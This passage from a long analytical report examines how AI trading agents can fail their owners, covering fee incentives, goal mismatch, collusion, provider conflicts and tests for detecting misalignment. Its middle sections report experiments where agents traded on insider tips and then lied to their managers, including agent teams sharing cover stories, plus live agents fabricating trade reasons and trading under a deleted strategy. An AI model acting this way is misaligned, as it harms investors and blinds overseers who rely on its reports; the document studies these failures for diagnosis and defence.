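The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. Investors also need to see positions and strategies. A manager who believes he is skilled can do the same damage as one who means to deceive.

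### What applies to an agent that earns nothing

A trading agent has no wealth of its own, so deposits, delayed bonuses and required investments can't influence it directly, though they may influence the company that built it. The option argument still applies when selection is one-sided. A reward equal to profit counts losses in full. But if a developer runs 50 copies of an agent, keeps the best and deletes the rest, a copy with a huge loss is deleted just like one with a small loss. Among copies with the same average return, those that take the most risk are the most likely to come first.

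Even human managers have a strong incentive to be selected by investors. *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers* (Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach, 2016) estimates that, for the average hedge fund, the future fees from money attracted by good results create an incentive at least 1.4 times as large as performance fees and managers' own stakes combined.

The Sharpe ratio results apply fully to AI agents, because they concern the ratio and the strategies that raise it. If an agent's training data contain no crash, selling insurance against one looks like risk-free profit. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* finds that maximising the Sharpe ratio over short periods harms investors with longer horizons, especially when expected returns tend to revert to their average. An agent scored every month could harm someone saving for retirement in the same way.

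Foster and Young's proof also applies to an agent's track record. But Robinhood notifies customers of every trade, while many hedge funds show investors only gains and losses. These notifications help if the customer understands the trades. A customer who sees her agent sell the same options each month needs to know that selling them could cost her most of her account.

It is less clear how often trading agents do this. Wang's agents could not trade options or borrow, and they tended to sell stocks that had fallen rather than hold them.

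A better score can also help. *Carrot and Stick* (Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero, 2021) shows that fees tied symmetrically to a suitable benchmark can bring the risk of a manager's portfolio close to what the investor wants. The equivalent for an agent would be a score that counts a shortfall against the benchmark as heavily as a gain. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* finds that restrictions on trading are also essential, because without them managers can undo the incentives in their fees.

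### Goals that agree until prices fall

Two agents can pursue different goals and still hold nearly the same amount of stock in a calm market. Suppose each has $50,000 in stocks and $50,000 in cash. The balancing agent keeps half the account in stocks. The protective agent holds as much stock as it can while making sure that the account would still be worth $80,000 if stocks fell 40%. It can lose $20,000, which is 40% of $50,000, so it also holds $50,000 in stocks. If stocks rise 2%, the balancing agent aims to hold $50,500 in stocks and the protective agent $52,500, a difference that few owners would notice.

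If stocks instead fall 30%, each account is worth $85,000, with $35,000 in stocks. The balancing agent buys another $7,500 of stock. The protective agent can afford to lose only another $5,000, so it sells $22,500 of stock.

| | Balancing agent | Protective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks after the trade | $42,500 | $12,500 |
| Account if stocks fall another 20% | $76,500 | $82,500 |
| Account if stocks return to their old price | $103,200 | $90,400 |

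An investor who needs $80,000 for a house next year would want the protective agent, while someone with decades until retirement would probably prefer the balancing one. After a year of calm prices, neither investor could have told which agent she had. Training on that year would not have moved an agent towards the right goal either, since it would have earned about the same reward by pursuing either one. In Wang's 2020 runs, the agents sold most of their stocks during the crash, much as the protective agent would, although their instructions set no minimum value for the account.

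A change in an exchange rate can expose the same kind of mismatch. In an example from Kurz and colleagues, a client holds €1.2 million in liquid assets and owes 1.4 million Swiss francs. On 14 January 2015 the debt was worth €1.17 million, so an agent told to keep €1.2 million available would also have covered the debt. The next day the franc rose sharply, which raised the debt to €1.36 million. The agent would still have met its target, but the client would have been about €162,000 short.

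Some losses in a changed market come from poor forecasts rather than a mismatch of goals. Kurz and colleagues also ran their simulated recommendations through the interest rates and exchange rates of 2022, combined with invented returns on growth assets. Clients ended up an average of €77,967 worse off than with a service that held cash, while managers, whose income didn't depend on the market, earned €8,816 more. Most of the clients' shortfall came from forecasts that were too mild. The worst scenario assumed that yields would rise by 1.5 percentage points, but the five-year government yield rose by almost three. The best option for each client, judged by the forecasts at the time, contained the same portfolio as the recommended one, and favouring the manager had cost no client more than €2,264.

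## Unlawful trades, concealment, collusion and providers' conflicts of interest

An agent can make money for an investor and still act against her interests. Suppose it buys $10,000 of a company's shares the day before the company announces a merger, and the shares rise 30%, earning her $3,000. If the agent bought the shares because somebody had leaked the merger, she has profited from insider trading, and the legal consequences may cost her more than she gained. If the agent then tells her it spotted a promising trend, she will credit it with a skill it doesn't have, and perhaps give it more money. Measuring alpha won't reveal the problem, because the $3,000 counts as alpha.

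### A tip about a merger

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) created the standard test of whether AI agents will trade on inside information and conceal it. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a stock trader at a simulated firm. GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager, although nobody had told it to do either.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in the same scenario. The agent manages a firm's portfolio. Public information suggests holding a stock, but the agent also has confidential news of an imminent merger. It decides whether to trade, explains the decision in a report to its manager, and then answers a direct question about what it knew. The agent gets no instruction to use or hide the tip.

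The researchers varied the agent's instructions from a version that emphasized compliance to a "ruthless" one that showed little concern for anything but the objective. They also varied the pressure on the agent. In some runs, the firm's survival was at stake. In others, the risk of getting caught was high or low, or the agent had a strong or weak earlier refusal on record. They ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 14,000 single-agent runs.

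They also tested teams of three agents, in which one gathers information, another recommends a trade, and the third decides and writes the report. The table shows results as a share of all runs.

| | Traded on the tip | Traded, and still hid the reason when questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 35.4% | 31.0% |
| Team of three | 68.2% | 62.2% |
| Team after honesty training | 37% | 30% |

Most single agents did not trade on the inside tip. Of those that did, about 88% (31.0/35.4) gave a false account and kept to it when questioned. In one run, a Llama model reasoned privately that it had traded on inside information and should deny this. It then told its manager that its algorithms had identified strong upward potential.

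Teams were about twice as likely to make the trade, but only slightly more likely to keep lying once they had made it (91%). The teams' messages contained shared cover stories. Colin Edsman's stock-trading agents divide their work in a similar way, but they run on Claude, which the experiment did not include.

The honesty training used general examples of admitting to dishonesty and disclosing harmful instructions, none of which involved insider trading. It nearly halved the number of unlawful trades, but the teams that still made them kept up a false account about 81% of the time. So even with this training, questioning the agent after a trade would be a poor safeguard.

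Instructions to behave ethically were also weak protection. Even with them, teams deceived their manager to the end in 80% of runs when the firm's survival was at stake. A second stage of training reduced this to 3%, although another language model judged most of the answers. In that stage, a model writes its own answers and is trained to bring its probabilities for each next word closer to those of a smaller model that has already had honesty training.

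The seven models are versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek from 2024 and early 2025, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show how often the OpenAI and Anthropic models on Robinhood would do the same. The averages also include results under the "ruthless" instructions, which partly encourage an agent to break the rules.

The scenario is artificial. The tip arrives just when the firm needs a profitable trade, a retail agent that reads prices and headlines may never receive such a tip, and a model might recognise the situation as a test. But an artificial scenario lets researchers change one pressure at a time and repeat the same decision, and the agent could always decline the trade or admit to it.

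Both points seem right to me, because they concern different quantities. The experiment estimates how often an agent misbehaves once it has a tip, not how often agents get tips. If one in a thousand of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts came across such a tip in a year, the single-agent rate of 35% would mean about 50 unlawful trades. But the one in a thousand is a guess, and the 35% comes from other models.

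### Invented reasons in live trading

Agents also give false reasons without any tip or threat. In the DX Terminal Pro tournament, where agents traded memecoins with their owners' ether, Barton and colleagues found fabrications in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later. For decisions not to trade, the share stayed between 41% and 54%. If that range holds for all of the roughly 7.2 million such decisions, the agents produced three to four million records containing fabrications.

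The owners depended on these records. They could change an agent's settings and written strategy, but Barton and colleagues explain in their earlier paper that only the agents could choose ordinary trades. An owner who reads that her agent is waiting because of an event that never happened may change the wrong setting.

In the company's second fleet, agents claimed income from funding payments, although the simulated accounts never paid any. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and it was still citing the deleted text three weeks later. Trading on withdrawn instructions is a more serious failure than reporting a wrong number.

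These figures come from the operator, and the paper doesn't define fabrication. They also don't show that the agents meant to deceive anyone, since a language model can invent a number just because it fits the text. The owner is misinformed either way, but the remedy may differ. Checking an agent's numbers against the data can catch invented ones, but it may miss an unlawful trade if the agent hides it while quoting accurate data.

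An agent's true statements can also mislead its owner. When agents opening a leveraged position stated how far the price was from liquidation, 5.8% of the positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% when they didn't. Barton and colleagues think that stating the distance was a sign of aggressive intent, but an owner could easily have taken it for caution. The researchers themselves judge agents by reconstructed trades and ignore the profits that the agents report.

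### How trading programs can learn to collude

An insider trade puts the agent's owner at risk, while collusion may make her richer at the expense of other investors. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) show in simulations that trading programs can learn to collude without communicating and without anyone intending it.

In the model, two informed traders know what an asset is worth, and noise traders buy or sell at random. Information-insensitive investors ignore news, selling when the price is above the asset's usual value and buying when it is below. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the informed traders and the noise traders. The asset then pays out what it is worth, and the next period begins with a new asset.

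Suppose such an asset is usually worth $100, but the informed traders, A and B, know that this one is worth $106. Each unit they buy raises the price by $1. Leaving out the noise traders, their profits are:

| Units bought by A and B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | $104.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | $103.00 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| 2.25 and 1.5 | $103.75 | $5.06 | $3.38 |

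The first row shows the competitive outcome, in which neither trader can gain by changing only its own order. In the second row, they trade as a cartel would, buying less so that the price stays lower. But each could then gain by buying more, as A does in the third row.

Punishment can remove that temptation. A gains 56 cents by buying more for one period. If both traders then go back to two units for the next two periods, A gives up 50 cents in each and ends up worse off. A and B can do this without an agreement and without seeing each other's orders, as long as they trade heavily after the price has moved more than it should have.

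Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs, a simple kind of reinforcement learner. Each program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each order size in each situation, which is defined by the asset's current value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. The programs place mostly random orders at first, then increasingly choose the order with the highest estimated profit.

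When prices contain little noise and there are many information-insensitive investors, the programs learn to punish each other in roughly this order:

1. Large orders look best early on, because they do well against a rival that trades at random.
2. As random orders become rarer, both programs trade heavily. Prices move strongly with value, and the expected profit from large orders falls to the competitive level.
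3. Occasional random orders reveal that small orders pay better after a period in which the price moved only moderately. Both programs start placing them, which makes such periods more common.
4. After a strong price move, large orders still look best. Both programs therefore trade heavily, and this works as a punishment even though neither program has a concept of punishing.

On average, the programs earned about 10% more than they would have under competition, which was about three quarters of the extra profit a cartel would have earned. This fits the example, where a full cartel earns 12.5% more.

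Two experiments support the explanation. When the researchers forced one program to trade more for a single period, it earned more and its rival lost. In the next period both traded heavily and did worse than usual. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, collusion disappeared.

### Collusion from a shared mistake

In noisy markets, a program can't infer enough from the previous price about what the other program did, so punishment can't work. Punishment also fails when there are few information-insensitive investors, because informed traders then have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know. In both cases, the programs still earned more than competitive profits because they mistakenly learned to avoid large orders.

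Suppose a large order earns $5 on average and a small one $4, but noise can raise or lower the result of a large order by $20. The program gives each new result a weight of 10% in its estimate. After a lucky result of $25, its estimate for large orders rises from $5 to $7. It keeps placing them, and later results bring the estimate back down. After an unlucky result of −$15, the estimate instead falls from $5 to $3. That is less than the $4 from a small order, so the program stops placing large orders and gets few new results that could correct the error.

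When both programs make this mistake, they buy less and the price stays more favourable to them. In this case, when the researchers forced one program to trade more for a period, it again earned more at its rival's expense. But the rival didn't respond, and the first program went back to small orders. Neither had learned that it could gain by trading more.

More noise weakens the first kind of collusion and strengthens the second. In Wharton's interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein explains that in calm markets the extra profit comes mainly from information-insensitive investors, such as retail traders who bet that recent price moves will reverse. In the example, they sell an asset worth $106 for $103 instead of $104. In noisy markets, the profit comes mainly from noise traders. Both kinds of collusion also make prices less informative and large trades more expensive.

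The gains go to the owners of the learning programs, and Goldstein names hedge funds as an example. A retail customer whose agent buys whatever has just fallen in price would be among the losers in a calm market.

### Doubts about real markets

The programs learned slowly, taking between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on their strategies, depending on the settings. At one period per second during American stock-market hours, that would be between three years and more than eight thousand years. The simulated market's rules never changed during that time.

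Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them. That solves the problem of time, but a program trained against simulated rivals might not cooperate with a real rival trained elsewhere.

Faster learning seems possible. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a more modern type of learning algorithm that sets product prices. It could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, which is about two trading days at one period per second. In 36% of simulations, the learned punishments made it unprofitable to undercut the other seller for one period. But the sellers in Frick's model see each other's prices and face predictable demand, which makes punishment much easier than in a stock market.

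The main experiments also use only two traders with identical algorithms. Collusion weakens as the number of traders grows. Identical algorithms help traders collude, but Dou and colleagues say neither kind of collusion requires them.

A better algorithm should also be able to exploit programs that mistakenly avoid large orders. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues let the programs choose how sophisticated their learning should be, and found that the programs may settle on less advanced settings that are more profitable for all of them. I find this less convincing as a prediction about real firms, because people choose a firm's software, and a fund that notices its rivals are trading too little has a reason to trade more.

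Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper rules out any agreement or intent. The objection has some merit for the second kind of collusion. Dou and colleagues concede that earlier research on pricing algorithms might not call it collusion, since no threat sustains it. Investors who trade at worse prices lose the same amount whatever it is called, but the name matters more for deciding whether anyone has broken the law.

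Market makers may be able to do something similar. In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong simulated competing market makers that learn by trial and error. The simulated market makers' spreads settled above the competitive level. Spreads that wide would raise costs for everyone who trades with them, including other people's agents.

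These results don't directly apply to agents such as Edsman's, because a language model normally doesn't retrain on the profit from each trade. A shared model can still cause problems. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can absorb many traders' mistakes if the mistakes are independent, but that agents running the same model may all make the same mistake. The memecoin agents that rushed into FEET within an hour may be an example, and most of them probably lost money on it.

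### What the provider earns from a trade

The company that supplies an agent or carries out its orders may gain from trades that don't help the customer. The simplest case is a fee on each trade. Suppose a provider earns one basis point (0.01%) of the value of each trade in a $20,000 account. If the agent trades twice the account's value in a year, the provider earns $4. If it trades 100 times the account's value, the provider earns $200, which is 1% of the customer's money. If the agent has no skill, the extra trading doesn't help the customer.

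One company can both write an agent's prompts and set a fee on its trades, as DX Research Group, which ran the memecoin tournament, did for its second fleet. The fee, called a builder fee, is charged by the maker of the trading software. It went from 4.5 basis points per trade to 14.5 and later to 5.5, so the fee for opening and closing a $5,000 position went from $4.50 to $14.50 and then to $5.50. Most of these accounts used imaginary money, so the company earned little from them.

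The company rewrote its tournament prompt to make agents less wary of fees, perhaps in a good-faith attempt to put the fees in context. But any operator that keeps part of the fees has a financial reason to make the same change, and a customer who sees only her own settings can't tell why the agent started trading more.

After an agent decides to trade, its broker can have a conflict of interest in choosing where to send the order. Some American brokers receive payments from the market makers they send customers' orders to. Suppose an agent orders 100 shares. One market maker would sell them at $50.03 and pays the broker nothing, while another would sell them at $50.04 and pays the broker 0.3 cents per share. If the broker chooses the second, it earns 30 cents and the customer pays $1 more. A notification that the agent bought 100 shares at $50.04 doesn't show that a better price was available.

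A provider could also use an agent to promote its own products. If the agent puts $50,000 into a fund that charges 0.60% a year when a nearly identical one charges 0.05%, the customer pays an extra $275 a year. The provider could put the expensive fund at the top of the agent's list and leave the cheaper one off, without telling the agent to prefer either. Agents in the second DX fleet favoured the contracts listed on their screen, but that list was based on market data rather than payments. Their behaviour shows that such steering could work, but it isn't evidence that any broker does it.

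### Recommendations that depend on wealth

An agent may favour expensive options even if nobody pays it to. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as personal shopping assistants in about 325,000 runs. The study covers shopping rather than trading, but it examines how agents use private information about their principals.

The researchers invented 32 customers who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every customer made the same requests, such as a flight to Chicago for a meeting. The agent could read the customer's profile or emails, and then recommended five options from a list of 200. The list and its prices were the same for everyone, so any difference in the recommendations had to come from the agent's information about the customer.

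The table shows how much more the recommended options cost, on average, when the customer was wealthy.

| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +$198 | +$284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +$177 | +$217 |
| GPT-5 | +$107 | +$191 |
| GPT-5.5 | +$92 | +$122 |
| GPT-5-nano | +$13 | +$56 |

These differences are not necessarily harmful. Wealthy travellers may prefer more comfortable seats, though Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they can't tell. The stronger evidence comes from customers who asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy customers and $128 to poor ones, although the list included a $91 ticket. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap shrank to about $20. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything other than price.

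A dollar limit worked better than the word "cheapest" and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hiding financial information also removed most of the gap. Hiding other facts did not, and sometimes widened it. Without employment information, Claude Opus 4.8's insurance gap rose from $284 to $317 a month. The agents could also work out wealth from emails. Claude Opus 4.8's gap on flights was $248 after it read only two emails, compared with $59 when it could read the whole inbox.

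The customers and their emails were invented, each conversation consisted of a single request, and no seller was paying for recommendations. Whether investment agents behave the same way is an open question. It would be harder to test because a trading agent usually has to know its customer's wealth, which can be a good reason to hold more stocks but not to choose a more expensive version of the same index fund.

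## How to tell bad luck, lack of skill and misalignment apart

A shopping agent that recommends more expensive flights to wealthy customers may be pursuing something those customers don't want, or it may have wrongly guessed that they care about comfort. Writers use "misalignment" in two senses, and only one of them covers the wrong guess.

An agent is misaligned in the broad sense if it systematically departs from its principal's interests, for whatever reason. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) comes close to this definition by treating AI alignment as a form of the economists' principal-agent problem, which arises when an agent's behaviour diverges from its principal's goals. An agent is misaligned in the narrow sense only if it pursues a different goal from its principal's. A market maker that keeps quoting too narrow a spread because its volatility estimate is out of date is misaligned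 only in the broad sense.

The broad sense is useful because an investor can observe behaviour but not goals, and a language model may not have a stable goal to find. But it includes lack of skill, so only the narrow sense can help to separate the two. The distinction matters because a better volatility estimate would fix the market maker, whereas more skill would only make an agent that trades to raise its provider's fees better at doing so. Kolt cites research in which more capable agents often scored higher on a flawed measure and lower on the true one.

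### What agency law expects

Kolt compares AI agents with human agents using the common law of agency, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. He doesn't claim that these rules legally bind software. They could help with diagnosis because an investor can often tell from an agent's records whether it followed them, without knowing its goals.

| Duty | What the law expects of a human agent | How a trading agent could fall short |
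|---|---|---|
| Information | Make a reasonable effort to tell the principal what she would want to know | It reports a promising trend when it traded on a tip |
| Authority | Follow lawful instructions, interpret them reasonably, and sometimes ask | It trades under a strategy that the owner has deleted |
| Loyalty | Act for the principal's benefit, not for its own or someone else's | It buys a fund because the fund pays its provider |
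| Delegation | Appoint helpers only with consent or in an emergency | It hands the account to another agent without asking |

An agent can't avoid using some discretion. Kolt discusses a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify what the agent may sell, to whom, or how, so the agent has to work out what the user would accept.

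However, we can't tell from a breach of duty alone what caused it. Kolt notes that human agents usually cause harm because of their motives, while AI agents often do so through lack of competence. The agent in DXRG's fleet that kept citing a deleted strategy may simply have had a faulty memory.

### When an imperfect agent is still worth using

People hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advice can be worth more than the fee. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out when this kind of delegation is rational. Their answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach (the decisions and options available to it).

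In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Bob can decide for her. He has better information, because he first learns one amount that isn't in the box. But he doesn't share her values. He is equally likely to value whatever is in the box at $4 more or $3 less than Alice does.

| Who decides | Alice's average result |
|---|---|
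| Alice | $2.00 |
| Bob, if he shared her values | $2.33 |
| Bob, with his own values | $1.92 |

Bob's information is worth 33 cents to Alice, but his different values cost her 42 cents, so she should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a score that also counts missed gains.

If Bob's values were off by less than $1 in either direction, he would make the same choices about this box as an aligned agent would, and Alice should delegate. She couldn't detect the misalignment from those choices, but a different box could reveal it. For example, if Bob overvalued every box by 90 cents, he would open one that was certain to lose her 50 cents.

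Herrmann and colleagues prove that, given a rich enough set of possible decisions, Alice should be willing to delegate all of them to Bob only if she would agree with his preferences once she knew what he believed and wanted. An investor who lets an agent rebalance two index funds needs much less agreement with it than one who lets it trade anything with leverage.

Reach can also outweigh a difference in values. In another example, Alice can open any of three boxes that come up and earns about $0.67 per decision. Bob shares her beliefs and values but can also get two better boxes, so he earns $1.90. He could keep $1.20 as a fee and still leave Alice with slightly more than she earns on her own. An agent's reach could also include worse options, such as borrowing.

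The theory assumes that both parties maximise expected value by their own standards, and that Alice can put probabilities on Bob's accuracy, values and reach, which are hard to find out in trading. For the stock-picking agents that Wang tested, the evidence shows no advantage in accuracy, so there is nothing to make up for even a small difference in values.

### How much returns can settle

Take the average alpha of −2.3% a year in Wang's runs and the one-year standard error of 7.2 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of time, so for a single agent with that true alpha, the expected result reaches two standard errors after

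(2 × 7.2 / 2.3)² ≈ 39 years

Even then, the measured alpha is as likely to fall short of the threshold as to pass it, so about half of such tests would miss the problem.

| True alpha per year | Years until the expected result reaches two standard errors | Years for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| −2.3% | 39 | 77 |
| −5% | 8 | 16 |
| −10% | 2 | 4 |
| −20% | 0.5 | 1 |

These figures assume that the agent and the market don't change, and a language model is unlikely to stay in use for 39 years. Very large losses do show up within a year or so, but returns alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

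Repeating a test on the same market can at least reduce the noise from the model itself. Wang's runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average across 54 pairs, which is more than half the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst of the six models in 2026. Fixing the seed doesn't help much, because it sets the codes that disguise the stocks but not the model's answers. Reruns with the same seed ended 5.4 points apart on average, although the software had changed slightly between some of them.

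If results are roughly normal, an average gap of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points per run. A developer whose new version is truly three points better would need about 19 runs of each version before the expected difference reached two standard errors, and those runs would still cover only one stretch of market history.

Small changes in timing matter too. Barton and colleagues ran three pairs of setups that were identical except that their schedules were 15 minutes apart. The results were −$88 and +$21 for one pair, +$17 and −$38 for another, and +$9 and −$75 for the third. This is a small sample, but the researchers say most of the effects they compare are smaller than these gaps. In another check, prompts that were identical to the last character produced results about $3,500 apart.

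Checking repeatedly makes it easier to mistake noise for a finding. Barton and colleagues describe a result whose p-value (the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if there were no real effect) went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as they reran the analysis. A customer who reviews her agent every week and stops using it at the first apparently significant loss runs the same risk.

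### A procedure in four steps

Suppose a customer tells her agent to keep between 50% and 70% of her money in stocks. In a year when an index fund gains 20%, the agent gains 5%. It kept an average of 40% in stocks, with a beta of 0.4. Its cash earned nothing. It also traded 25 times the account's value, at a cost of 0.1% of the amount traded.

| Part of the gap | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Caution that the mandate allowed (beta of 0.5 instead of 1) | −10.0 |
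| Caution beyond the mandate (0.4 instead of 0.5) | −2.0 |
| Trading costs | −2.5 |
| Choice of stocks and everything else | −0.5 |
| Total | −15.0 |

The first step is to subtract the part of the shortfall that comes from exposure the mandate allowed. The customer accepted that she might trail by ten points when she let the agent hold half her money in cash. The other two points need an explanation, though the agent may have misread the instruction rather than ignored it.

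Costs come next because they are much easier to measure than alpha. The broker's records show the 2.5 points of costs after one year, while an alpha of that size would take about 33 years to reach two standard errors. Measuring costs separately doesn't excuse them if the agent's choices turn out to be no better than chance.

The third step compares the agent's trades with trades in randomly chosen stocks on the same days, with the same direction and size. Both sets then face the same market, which removes much of the luck. The random stocks also have to fit the mandate, so they come from the same sector as the agent's pick if the owner chose the sectors, and from any sector if she left that choice to the agent. Wang's agents had an average rank of 48 against random stocks from the same sector but 55 against stocks from any sector, so their choice of sectors may have helped a little.

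Because the random portfolios copy the agent's exposure, they can't show whether it entered and left the market at good times. Testing that requires a separate comparison with a portfolio that keeps a constant share in stocks. An agent that ranks far below 50 over many decisions is probably making a systematic mistake or pursuing another goal.

The final step tests whether the agent's choices respond to things its principal doesn't care about, such as the order of a list or the commission a fund pays the provider. The tester should change one of these and check whether the choices change, because correlations can mislead. Wang's agents sold 31.4% of their stocks that had bad headlines and 20.3% of their other stocks, but they were reacting mostly to prices. Agents that couldn't see the headlines sold 31.2% of the stocks with bad news.

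Testers also need to repeat each version of the test many times. Barton and colleagues gave models the same 280 market situations three times and required a trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models did so in roughly 90% to 95%. If a tester reorders a list once and a Qwen agent picks something else, that is very little evidence that the order caused the change. The tester has to show that the agent picks one option more often after the reordering, across many repeats.

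If an agent responds to something irrelevant, that shows misalignment only in the broad sense. DXRG's agents favoured contracts that appeared on their screen, perhaps just because they knew less about the others. Showing them the full list would test that explanation. If an agent keeps choosing its provider's fund even after the tester shuffles the list and shows it both funds' fees, a goal or trained habit that favours the provider becomes a more likely explanation.

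### Why behaviour shows sooner than profit

Barton and colleagues say they can read patterns in an agent's choices within a day, while financial results take weeks. A choice is visible as soon as the agent makes it, and the market's later moves don't add noise to it.

For example, a customer might have no reason to prefer either of two nearly identical funds except that one charges 0.55 percentage points more a year. A tester hides the fees and repeatedly asks the agent to choose between the funds. An unbiased agent would pick the expensive one half the time. If the agent's true rate is 70%, the expected difference reaches two standard errors after 25 independent choices, and about 47 choices give an 80% chance of detecting it.

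The same bias costs the customer only about 0.11% of her money a year. With Wang's standard error, that loss would take over 17,000 years of returns to reach two standard errors.

The test is valid only if the 25 choices are independent, and choices made minutes apart from the same data may not be. It also measures only how often the agent prefers the expensive fund, not how much this costs investors. The cost comes from the difference in fees, so a strong bias between two equally cheap funds would be harmless.

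A developer with complete records can do the first three steps without calling the model again. The experiments in the fourth step require new calls and control over the prompt. A customer who connects her own agent to a brokerage can run these experiments herself, but one who uses a broker's built-in agent usually has to rely on the provider to run them.

### Five cases

The verdicts in this table use the narrow sense of misalignment.

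| Case | What decides it | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant-product pool trails holding the assets | The program follows a formula that depositors could read | A poor mandate for anyone whose fees don't cover the loss; no misalignment | Code that departs from the formula |
| An agent with much of its money in cash trails a rising market | Exposure accounts for most of the gap | Caution within an open mandate | An instruction to stay invested, or more cash whenever the provider earns more on it |
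| An agent uses the same leverage at every level of volatility | Risk rises while leverage stays the same | Lack of skill if the agent chose the leverage; obedience if the owner set it | Leverage that rises with the provider's fees, which would suggest misalignment |
| A strategy earns steady gains but has a hidden tail risk | The positions would lose heavily in a crash | Good luck so far; misaligned if the agent takes the risk to raise its score | The owner's informed consent, or the same trades under a score that counts crashes, which would suggest a bad forecast |
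| An agent trades on inside information and hides it | The trade depends on the tip, and the report leaves the tip out | Misaligned, even if the trade makes money | The same trade when the tester removes the tip, or an owner who asked for it |

The strategy with hidden tail risk could pass the first three steps. In a year without a crash, a regression on past returns shows little exposure to one. Costs may be low, and the agent's trades may do better than random ones. The analyst therefore has to calculate exposure from the positions, for example by working out what they would be worth if the market fell 20% overnight. The analyst can do this in a day, without waiting for a crash.

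An insider trade can pass the same steps, so replaying the decision many times without the tip is more informative. In the merger experiment, public information favoured holding the stock, so an agent that bought more of it was probably acting on the tip. A false explanation alone is weaker evidence, because language models also invent reasons for ordinary trades. The evidence is stronger if the agent reports everything else accurately but keeps leaving out the tip, especially when its manager asks directly.

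The verdict on leverage depends most on the mandate, because the trades alone don't show whether the owner or the agent chose the leverage.

### If the investor cares only about money

A dollar lost last year is the same loss to an investor whatever caused it. Herrmann and colleagues' criterion for delegation depends only on the results that the principal expects, and she has no reason to care about an agent's values if they never affect its decisions.

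An investor deciding what to do about an agent's poor results needs to know their cause, because it affects what she should expect next. Suppose three agents each trailed a suitable benchmark by six percentage points last year. One had bad luck and should match the benchmark next year on average. Another paid six points in trading costs and will probably do so again. The third put her money into its provider's expensive funds, and could cost her more next year if the provider raises its fees.

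The remedies differ too. Replacing the unlucky agent gains nothing on average. Limiting trading would help with the unskilled agent, while a more capable model might help only if it traded less or chose better investments. A more capable model could make matters worse with the misaligned agent if it still favoured the provider, so the investor would do better to change providers or restrict which funds the agent can buy.

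An investor can skip the diagnosis if the same remedy works for every likely cause. For example, if she wants only the market's return and sees no advantage in using an agent, she can move her money to an index fund without finding out why the agent fell behind.

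## Limits on the agent and responsibility for its losses

An investor who keeps her agent instead of moving to an index fund can restrict it in two ways. She can write a rule into its prompt, such as "keep 30% in cash", or use software between the agent and the exchange to reject any order that breaks the rule. A rule in the prompt is easier to set up, but it works only if the model follows it at every decision.

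### Written rules that changed behaviour

Wang tested written rules in a smaller version of the stock-picking benchmark rta-bench-1, limited to nine large stocks and index funds. GPT-5.6 Luna traded in each of the three market periods twice with the ordinary prompt and twice with each rule added, giving six pairs per rule. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

| Rule added to the prompt | Share in stocks | Largest drawdown | Return |
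|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30% cash when the market is uncertain or risk-off | −30.3 | −9.4 | −5.6 |
| Sell any stock that falls 8% below its purchase price | −10.4 | −5.0 | −4.9 |
| At most 25% in one stock | −7.6 | −3.0 | −8.1 |
| Prefer stocks above their 200-day average | −3.8 | −2.3 | −0.4 |
| All four rules | −28.1 | −8.0 | −7.5 |
| 30% cash at all times | −36.7 | −12.7 | −4.2 |
| 50% cash at all times | −49.6 | −18.4 | +0.1 |

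The rule for uncertain markets lowered the share held in stocks in all six pairs, and on its own it lowered the share about as much as all four rules together. An owner can apparently reduce drawdowns with this one-sentence rule.

She shouldn't expect a higher return. None of the changes was clearly different from zero, and in an earlier trial with three models, the same four rules raised returns by 7.3 points instead of lowering them. The effect depends mostly on the market. Keeping 30% in cash at all times gained 11.9 points in 2022, when stocks fell slowly, and lost 21.4 points in 2020, when they rebounded.

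The agents also cut stocks by more than the rule required. The 30% cash rule allowed 70% in stocks, but a cut of 36.7 percentage points leaves at most 63.3% in an account that can't borrow.

### When a written rule is enough

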